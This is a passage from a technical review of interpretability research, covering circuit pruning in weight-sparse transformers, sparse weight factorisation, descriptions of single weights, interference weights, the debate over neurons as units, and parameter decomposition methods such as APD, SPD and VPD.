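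The replication is also an inexact test of the original circuits because it removed nodes differently. Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their average value, whereas Drori set them to zero after finding that this usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then need about 100 nodes. Another researcher commented on the post that they had generally found averages to give smaller circuits.

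Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. As a partial check, they restricted every node in a circuit to two values. This often worked, but not for every task, and some nodes clearly need more values. One node in the bracket circuit has three, for outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Resampling the nodes outside a circuit was also a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

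They defended mean ablation by arguing that putting a network into an unnatural state should harm its performance much more often than help it. This is plausible for a state chosen at random, but pruning searches a huge number of combinations for the ones that help, so even rare exceptions matter. The nonsense task and the changed nodes are examples of what such a search can find.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand are better supported than the average over 20 tasks. They tested the constant query in the full model, and the bracket circuit correctly predicted a mistake the full model makes. Drori's criticism applies most directly to circuits supported only by their small size and low loss.

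Lucius Bushnaq, who works on splitting weights into summed parts, replied to Drori that his team had seen similar problems. He explained that one can get almost any result in a large network by removing nodes whose effects cancel in the right way. For example, a circuit might contribute 1 to the right answer while two nodes outside it contribute 4 and −4. Removing both nodes leaves the total at 1, so both seem irrelevant, even though removing only the first gives −3 and removing only the second gives 5.

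Bushnaq's remedy is to remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do as much damage as possible. A circuit passes only if it works whichever of the other nodes are present. He argues that this also makes it unnecessary to fix the divisors in layer normalisation. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so his team makes it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs.

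### Sparse weights without sparse training

The expense of sparse training has led to attempts to get sparse connections from a model that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices:

```
W ≈ A · B
```

The numbers between A and B act as new units. Each reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B, and a researcher can ablate it like any other unit. The method fits A and B by minimising the error in the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text.

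Yan and colleagues applied this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, then adjusted the nonzero values while leaving the zeros in place. For comparison, they trained a sparse model of the same size from scratch. The table gives each model's loss at predicting text:

| Model | Tokens used | Nonzero weights in the layers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, factorised | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
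| The same, with nonzero values adjusted | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The factorised model reached the same loss with less than 1% of the tokens, not counting the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also factorised a single matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters, whereas sparse training has so far been limited to much smaller models.

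They then looked for circuits in both models. On two tasks, choosing a later year and choosing a pronoun to match a name, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On two others, indirect object identification and completing a function's documentation, removing the sparse model's circuits did almost no harm to performance or slightly improved it. The factorised model's circuits passed on all four tasks.

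These failures are weak evidence against the approach of Gao and colleagues, because Yan and colleagues tested a much milder version of it. About a third of the weights in their sparse model were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models, and they did not limit its activations. They also chose nodes by a gradient-based estimate of importance. Gao and colleagues had found that this type of method gives much larger circuits than learned masks do. The sparse model may also have been worse at the two tasks because it was trained on fewer than 3 billion tokens, while the factorised model built on what GPT-2 had already learned.

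## Describing single weights over all the training text

The units in the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues studied also have connections outside the circuit, so a name such as "quote detector" may be incomplete or wrong for other Python code. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights without choosing a task first. They used text that resembles the model's whole training set to look for the tokens on which each weight matters.

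They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. Two had most of their weights held at zero during training: the Python model from Gao and colleagues (about 99% zeros) and a story model from Drori's replication (about 98%). The other two were dense: a story model with the same architecture as the sparse story model, and Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose language model.

### How a language model describes a weight

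The procedure for each weight has three steps:

1. Run the model on the text twice, once as normal and once with the weight set to zero. At every token, measure how much the next-token probabilities change.
2. Take the tokens that account for 90% of the total change and show them to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Ask it for a short Python function that returns "true" wherever the weight should matter. Collect 100 of these functions and keep the one with the highest score.

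To score a function f, the researchers run the model with the weight switched on only where f is true, and again with it switched on only where f is false. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by Δ, then

```
recovery = 1 − (rise in loss, weight on only where f is true) / Δ
inverse  = 1 − (rise in loss, weight on only where f is false) / Δ
score    = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)
```

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping the weight on only at digits reduces the rise to 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it on everywhere except at digits reduces the rise to 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which passes the researchers' threshold of 0.75. For one real weight in the Python model, the best function, which checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`, has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

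A function that is always true would get a perfect score, so the researchers reject any function that is true at more than half of the tokens. This also limits the score a function can get by chance to about 0.5, because a function that is true at a random fraction p of tokens scores about p.

The best of 100 functions could still be one that merely fits quirks of the sample, so the researchers tested each chosen function on new text, and then on ten more samples. In the strictest test, a weight passed only if its average score over the ten samples was high enough and reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

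| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of the workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives figures for new text of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The strictest test is more informative because many of the dense models' passes depended on the sample. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples, compared with about 85–90% in the sparse models.

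The two story models offer the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Part of the gap between them may reflect how much each weight affects the loss. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights, those that change the loss by at least 0.0001, passed the strictest test. The dense models have hardly any weights that influential, and when a weight's effect is tiny, noise can hide even a simple role.

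The pass rates also depend on which language model writes the functions. Switching between four language models changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four networks stayed the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they count parameters that are zero, which need no explanation because they do nothing.

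### What a unit's name leaves out

A weight's description can be more specific than the name of the unit it feeds. One unit in the Python model is active mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

In the sparse story model, a unit that appears to detect speech verbs, such as "whispered" and "announced", has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise the unit's activation on speech verbs. Three lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", which the unit might otherwise confuse with speech. Seven respond to punctuation, and the rest to modal verbs or particular words. Not all 20 descriptions pass the test (the one for "would" and "could" scores only 0.27), so this account of the unit is partly interpretation.

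A weight may also have no good description unless the function can use earlier tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while the best one that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83.

Most of the functions check one token, and few check more than two or three neighbouring ones. They cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method would fail on a weight with that role. Even a successful function only predicts when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight computes, so the pass rates don't measure the share of weights that researchers understand.

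### Large weights that make predictions worse

In dense models, a raw weight usually connects a unit to a residual stream coordinate that need not mean anything. Researchers can remove these coordinates by multiplying the matrices along a path, as Huang and colleagues did for their D-RASP tables. Each entry in the product is a virtual weight, the effective connection between two named things, such as two learned features, or a token and a possible next token.

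Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, computed these weights for a one-layer transformer trained at Anthropic on English text and code. For the direct path from a current token t to a next token u, the virtual weight is

```
v(t → u) = U_u · E_t
```

where E_t is the vector that represents t, and U_u is the row of the final matrix that scores u. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, there are nearly 17 million of these weights. They all come from two matrices with about 2.1 million entries and pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so training cannot set each one independently. Strengthening a useful connection can create others that serve no purpose, much as each feature in the pentagon example also registered on its neighbours. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or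 harmful to the model's behaviour.

The clearest example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path points to "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training text. Attention favours "ely" and the MLP layer favours "ATION", which are also wrong. The model still predicts "E" because every path gives it a fairly high score.

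The researchers expected the MLP layer's neurons to mix unrelated concepts, so they replaced the layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the layer's output using only a few active features at a time. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs produced about 331 million virtual weights from a model with 2.9 million parameters.

Turner and colleagues gave these weights two scores. Helpfulness is the average rise in the training loss when a weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. It is expensive to compute, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Effectiveness is a cheaper estimate of how much a weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a direct virtual weight v from the current token to a next token with probability p, it reduces to the average of

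```
½ · v² · p · (1 − p)
```

A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.1 contributes 0.18. A weight of 5 towards a token with a probability of one in a million contributes only about 0.00001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect when other paths have already made its target implausible. The link from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

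### Reading circuits from virtual weights

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were useful and pointed to pieces of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful.

A third feature is active on line breaks in repetitive code. Attention supplies a signal that the text is code, both at line breaks and at other whitespace, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens cancel this signal everywhere except at line breaks. These negative weights matter most, but the largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Judging weights by size can therefore wrongly suggest that the feature depends on position. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two position inputs add up to a nearly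 constant amount.

Ranking by effectiveness is more reliable, but it does not separate all the helpful weights from the harmful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each family of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

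Many virtual weights were unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The original transformer finished training with a loss of about 3.33. Choosing which weights to remove by their size instead raised the loss considerably more.

But 30% of the 331 million weights is still about 99 million, in a model with only one layer. Nearly half of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, though removing many at once could have effects that this estimate misses. They suspect that better scores would not make the model much sparser and that researchers need a better set of units, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech.

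Anyone who draws a circuit from the largest virtual weights should therefore check that those connections affect the output on real text. Both this study and the one on sparse models measure effects on text like the training data, so a weight that has no effect on such text could still matter on unusual inputs.

### The argument over neurons

Turner and colleagues used learned features because they accepted what had become the standard view, that a neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) argued for this view on the grounds that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. Its example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls that the typical neuron in the small language model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

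Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the examples from InceptionV1. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also revisits a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but he now reports that none do.

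His strongest evidence comes from retraining the network. When he improved its architecture, without changing its size or training data, the share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have had the most mixed neurons, but their neurons instead covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

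For language models, the evidence depends more on judgement. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations are included. He explains many apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation is plausible when researchers can watch the change happen during training, but a finished neuron's activations alone would be weak evidence for it, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts.

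Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by using them to predict when the neurons fire and how strongly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The second result is better evidence, because a description that gets only the general topic right could do well against random text. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

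Tigges and colleagues also found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai points out that this test left out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. The router may also account for some of the apparent clarity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and using an ordinary clustering method in place of the router produced nearly the same effect. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

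Shone and Dunlap defend neurons differently, by looking at what each one contributes to the output. A neuron always writes along the same direction in the residual stream, and its activation sets the amount and the sign. The neuron that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts therefore has a consistent effect, even though its inputs look mixed. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers the older objection that each layer might represent concepts in its own way.

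Their finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once does not show that each neuron contributes only one concept. A direction could combine two concepts that matter in different contexts and still pass that test.

Practical comparisons don't clearly favour either neurons or learned alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle, but also cites standard evaluations in which learned features were more interpretable than neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant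 change to the overall picture. Cammarata says it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Even if the argument were settled in favour of neurons, the connections between them would still need explaining. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is misleading even though nobody disputes what those two tokens mean. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference when researchers split the weight matrices themselves into parts, because those parts also have to communicate through the residual stream.

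## Splitting weight matrices into parts, tested where the answer is known

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. It learns these parts, whereas neurons come from the network's architecture and virtual weights come from multiplying its matrices together.

### One matrix, two ways to split it

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a two-by-two matrix. Here are two ways to write that matrix as a sum:

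```
[2  1]   [2  0]   [0  1]
[1  2] = [1  0] + [0  2]

[2  1]         [1  1]         [ 1  −1]
[1  2] = 1.5 · [1  1] + 0.5 · [−1   1]
```

All four parts have rank one, so each reads a single direction from the input and writes a single direction to the output. In the first split, each part reads one input number. In the second, one part reads the sum of the two numbers and the other reads their difference.

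Nothing in the matrix itself favours either split. But suppose the inputs are one-hot, so that only one number is on at a time. For the input (1, 0), the layer outputs (2, 1). The first column supplies all of that and the second supplies nothing, so we could remove the second without changing the output. In the other split, the two parts supply (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the layer needs both. Other inputs reverse the result:

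| Input | Output | Parts needed, split by column | Parts needed, split by sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

Choosing between the splits therefore requires the data. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, doesn't use the data and always returns the second split. It also never finds more parts than the matrix's rank, which rules it out for the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. That network's first matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per feature, and its natural split has five parts. Singular value decomposition finds only two, and most inputs need both.

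Whether a weight is needed also depends on later layers. When the toy network reconstructs its features from the two dimensions, its ReLU removes most of the interference between features, so the weights for an absent feature are unnecessary even though their immediate output isn't zero.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into a training procedure, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It starts with a set of random parts, each as large as the whole network, so that one part can span several layers. Training then aims to make the parts add up to the network's weights, while keeping each part simple and using few of them for each input.

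Each aim rules out a trivial answer. Without the first, the parts could describe a different network that happens to give the same outputs. Without the second, almost any way of dividing the weights would qualify. Without the third, the whole network could count as one part, and no input would need more than that part.

Braun and colleagues call the first aim faithfulness, but it is weaker than mechanistic faithfulness. For example, the sum-and-difference split adds up to the right matrix but poorly describes a layer that receives only one-hot inputs.

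The three aims correspond to three losses:

```
faithfulness = average of (original weight − sum of the parts)²
minimality   = difference between the original output
               and the output using only the top k parts
simplicity   = Σ λ^p over the matrices of the active parts
```

The λ values are a matrix's singular values, the strengths of the rank-one pieces that singular value decomposition splits it into. When p is between 0 and 1, the penalty favours parts made of few such pieces.

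To pick the top k parts, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for a given input, because testing every combination of removals would take too many runs. It then adds up the k parts with the largest estimates, runs the network on those weights alone, and trains the parts to reproduce the original network's output. The researchers set k for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs could use more parts than others. In some experiments they also trained the parts to match hidden activations, because the parts can otherwise learn a different computation that gives the same output.

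Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of small network for which they thought they knew the right parts. The first was the toy model of superposition, in two sizes. In both, APD found a part for every column of the matrix. The parts pointed in almost exactly the right direction but were about 7–11% too small, and Braun and colleagues suspect this was because the simplicity penalty conflicted with the need to reproduce the output. The smaller model was also fragile, and APD worked on it only after they changed how they computed the attributions.

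The second network computes x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, but has only 50 neurons. If each neuron handled one input, half of the inputs would have no neuron. The trained network does better by spreading each function over several neurons, so its neurons are not the right parts. APD started with 130 candidate parts, to allow for some falling out of use, and found a part for each of the 100 functions. Each part used mostly the same neurons as the original network did for that function.

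Braun and colleagues then removed half of the parts at random. Outputs barely changed if they kept the parts for the active inputs, but changed a great deal if they didn't. Some parts also helped slightly to compute a second function, so removing them caused errors on inputs they should not have affected. This mixing was more common in the third network, which splits the 50 neurons between two layers, but APD still found parts that spanned both layers.

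### Replacing attributions with random partial ablation

Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) listed three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Every part takes as much memory as the whole network. The results depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Gradients are often poor estimates of what happens when a part is removed.

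Their replacement, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), splits each matrix into rank-one parts called subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix and stores only the direction it reads and the direction it writes, so for a 1,000 by 50 matrix it takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, and researchers can later group those that always work together into larger parts.

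SPD also drops k. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1, based on how strongly the current input lies along the subcomponent's reading direction. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

```
m = g + (1 − g)·r
```

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0 may have any strength from nothing to full, and the output has to stay the same regardless.

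Four losses train the subcomponents and the predictions of g together. One makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, as in APD. Two compare outputs with the original network's, one with every matrix randomly masked and the other with one matrix masked at a time. The last penalises Σg^p, which pushes every importance towards zero unless that worsens the match to the original network's outputs.

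In the two-by-two example with input (1, 0), setting g = 0 for the part that reads the difference would give the output (1.5 + 0.5r, 1.5 − 0.5r), which is right only when r = 1. Both parts of that split therefore need g = 1, for a total of 2, while the column split needs a total of 1.

Partial ablation catches errors that complete removal misses. In the XOR network, multiply all the weights that leave the inputs by m, and give the network the input (1, 1):

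| m | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct output is 0, and the network still returns 0 without these weights. Only setting them to an intermediate strength shows that the network was using them.

Giving unneeded parts random strengths also prevents another kind of error. Suppose five features, arranged as the corners of a pentagon, pass through a layer that leaves everything unchanged. The layer's matrix is the two-by-two identity, which takes two rank-one parts, both always on. A false decomposition could use five parts, each of which passes on one feature. These add up to 2.5 times the identity, but two filler parts that add up to −1.5 times the identity would correct the total. If unneeded parts were always fully off, this decomposition would look better than the true one, because an input with one feature would need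 only one part instead of two. With random strengths, the filler sometimes comes on. When it is fully on and the parts for the other four features are off, the feature comes out reversed and at half its size.

This is the remedy that Bushnaq later recommended for the circuits in Drori's sparse models.

### What SPD recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the APD tests and added harder ones, including a version of the superposition model with an identity matrix in the middle. The table compares the learned parts with the columns of the first matrix. A perfect score is 1 for both direction (average cosine similarity) and size (average ratio of lengths).

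| Model | APD, direction | APD, size | SPD, direction | SPD, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the smaller identity model, SPD found five subcomponents for the first matrix and two for the identity, and shrank all the spare ones to almost nothing. Many other pairs add up to the same identity matrix, so only the sum of these two describes what the layer does, and naming each one separately would be wasted effort.

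In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, SPD agreed with APD about the matrix leading into the neurons, splitting it into 100 subcomponents, one per function. But APD had also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that all switched on together. These amount to a single part that carries the neurons' activations back to the residual stream, whichever function is in use.

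Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand which answer was right, but concluded that APD's was wrong, probably because of a badly chosen k. They had good reasons. Unlike APD's parts, SPD's did not also compute some of a second function, and they matched the original neurons' contributions more closely. Still, this was one of the networks on which APD had supposedly recovered the known parts, so the "known" answer for this matrix had been partly a guess.

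SPD also worked on a version with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD had trouble with more than two layers. SPD found 102 parts in the weights leading into the neurons, each spanning all three layers, and one large part in the weights leading out. However, the results for the two- and three-layer networks depended on the random starting point.

### An induction head and two facts about sport

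In a transformer, unlike in these toy models, how much a word matters can depend on the words around it. In "by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for what comes next, but a predictor that processes one token at a time may give both the same importance. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) therefore adds a small attention layer to SPD's importance predictors.

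They first tested this on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. A special token appears at a random place in the input and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. The model can only do this with an induction head, the two-step circuit that Huang and colleagues recovered from their list-copying network.

SPD found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first head's value matrix. These were important almost exclusively at the positions where the two-step circuit needs them. SPD found 11 subcomponents in the second head's value matrix, about five of which were active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this matrix has more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction.

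With everything else removed, the decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's, but its attention patterns matched closely only in the second layer. The divergence there was 0.002, compared with 0.385 in the first layer. This difference may be harmless, because a head with no active query or key subcomponents spreads its attention evenly, and most positions in the first layer have no bearing on the answer. Still, the close match in outputs doesn't extend to everything the first head does.

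They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. With so little data, most of the model is idle, and training can use the idle weights to build a new computation instead of describing the existing one. To discourage this, they added losses computed with only a random selection of matrices replaced at a time, so the parts also have to work alongside the original weights.

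This left 96 active subcomponents. Three in the first MLP layer were each specific to one athlete: two for pieces of Bryant's name and one for "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original GPT-2 made the right sport much less likely for that athlete and hardly affected the other. When prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still output "Tiger Woods".

Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stores these facts. The edits show that the directions carry information that GPT-2 uses to name the sport, but they are weaker evidence about storage because, as the researchers note, earlier work found that a fact can be edited in a place where the network does not store it. Two sentences are also limited evidence of what the same subcomponents do in other text, although a check on 100 made-up facts suggested that the effect was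 not limited to the original pair.

### Splitting gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a method called L3D. It measures the difference between the network's output on one input and a reference output, which comes from running the network on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes the gradient of that difference, which lists how fast the difference would change if each weight changed. Weights that play no part in processing the first input have a gradient of zero.

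L3D then looks for a set of directions in weight space such that any such gradient can be written as a weighted sum of a few of them. The directions don't have to add up to the network's weights. Each describes a way to change the network that would affect its output on some inputs but not others.

| Network | Directions | Error in reproducing gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 19% |
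| Weighted sums of 10 inputs | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of 5 inputs | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of a small story model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier | 100 | 23% |

In all three toy networks, each direction corresponded to one input. For the weighted sums, Chrisman and colleagues could read the weights off the directions, and these closely matched the true values (r² = 0.92). Some of the error came from their settings, which let each gradient use 10% of the available directions on average. For the network that squares five inputs, that is half a direction per gradient.

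Moving the toy networks' weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs that direction was supposed to affect. In the story model, many directions had recognisable themes, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". The image classifier's directions were harder to interpret even though they reproduced the gradients better, so reproducing the gradients well does not guarantee readable parts.

The main weakness of L3D is that a gradient describes only very small changes. This can be misleading, as in the XOR table above, where the output goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as the weights shrink. Chrisman and colleagues found that local estimates worked well in their toy models, but they don't know whether this is true of all circuits. SPD avoids the problem by removing the parts themselves, but it needs many more runs of the network.

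### Cost, settings and larger networks

Braun and colleagues estimated that the computation APD requires could in the worst case grow with the square of the number of weights, which would make it useless for a language model. Using subcomponents avoids most of that computation. Goodfire's announcement of SPD, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, still described the computation required as significant, though possibly no more than for sparse autoencoders and similar methods.

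Sensitivity to settings is the more serious objection, because a wrong setting can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable. SPD no longer needs k, but researchers must still choose how heavily to penalise importance. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty too high on the network with 100 functions, SPD split the outgoing matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function, much as APD had. When they set it too low, each function used many subcomponents of the incoming matrix. At the high setting, importances fell far below 1 and the outputs no longer matched well, which are warning signs a researcher could notice without knowing the answer. Goodfire acknowledges that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity".

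The toy networks may also be easier to decompose than real ones. In the 100-function network, the inputs lie along random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. These directions hardly overlap, so separating the inputs on the way into the neurons is a weak test. Parameter decomposition most needs to handle computation in superposition, but this network is "(probably) not" doing that, according to the title of a later analysis by Bhagat and colleagues that Bushnaq and colleagues cite.

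APD and SPD both assume that a network's weights are a sum of separately removable parts. Some theoretical designs for computing in superposition have this property, but training is not guaranteed to produce it. A ReLU unit responds to the total of its inputs, so the effect of one part can depend on what the others contribute.

A correct decomposition also might not match the modules a person would name. In the XOR network, the matrix leading into h1 and h2 already has rank one, because both units read the sum of the inputs. Over the four inputs, a decomposition that leaves the matrix whole uses a part three times, while one that splits it between the units uses parts four times. SPD's criteria therefore favour a single part that sends the sum to both units, even though h1 counts the active inputs and h2 detects when both are active. The units do different jobs because of h2's bias, and neither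 APD nor SPD decomposes biases.

The toy models show that the method can find parts that cut across neurons and layers, which earlier ways of dividing a network could not do. They are weaker evidence on whether its safeguards are strong enough. Random strengths rarely produce the worst combination. For example, the chance that 20 unneeded parts all fall below a tenth of their strength at once is 1 in 10²⁰. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody had applied SPD to a full language model, or measured how well its decompositions hold up when an adversary chooses what to remove.

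## Splitting the weights of a small language model into parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues address both gaps with adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), a successor to SPD. To test it, they trained a small language model on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and six attention heads per layer. VPD splits the 24 matrices of the attention and MLP layers, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, but not the token embeddings.

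### Five losses and an adversary

As in SPD, each matrix becomes a sum of rank-one subcomponents, and a second network predicts the causal importance g of each one at each token. The subcomponent then runs at a strength m, its mask:

```
m = g + (1 − g)·r      with r between 0 and 1, so g ≤ m ≤ 1
```

The model's output should stay the same for every allowed choice of r. Training minimises five losses:

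1. The change in the output when an adversary, a separate optimiser, picks the values of r that do the most damage.
2. The change in the output when r is random.
3. The total importance, Σg^p, which keeps down the number of subcomponents in use.
4. An extra charge for subcomponents that are important on many tokens.
5. The squared difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Any difference that remains counts as one more part, with an importance of zero, so the adversary can remove it too.

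The adversary and the penalty on frequent use are the main additions to SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty because they had found that a rank-one subcomponent can still have two unrelated roles, one when the activation is positive and one when it is negative. The penalty multiplies a subcomponent's importance by log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of tokens in the batch on which it is important. One subcomponent that matters on eight tokens has a penalty of 8·log₂(9), or about 25.4. Two that matter on four tokens each have a combined penalty of 2·4·log₂(5), or about 18.6, so the penalty favours separating the two roles.

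VPD uses an adversary because some errors appear only in certain combinations of parts. Two parts that add 4 and −4 to a token's score, like the nodes in Bushnaq's reply to Drori, can be removed together without changing the score, but not separately, so under VPD's rule both count as important. Random strengths would reveal a single pair like this fairly easily, but they are much less effective at revealing many small errors. With 100 such pairs, random strengths typically shift the score by about 16, while the worst combination, with every positive part on and every negative part off, shifts it by 400.

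Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. It has one part for each input in the data, made so that the network gives the right output when it runs on that part alone. Each part counts as important only on its own input. A filler part, which is never important, makes the total equal the original weights. Every input then needs only one part and every output is correct, although the parts were built without looking inside the network. The table passes if the unneeded parts are always removed together, but it fails if some of them may stay, because the parts for other inputs then interfere.

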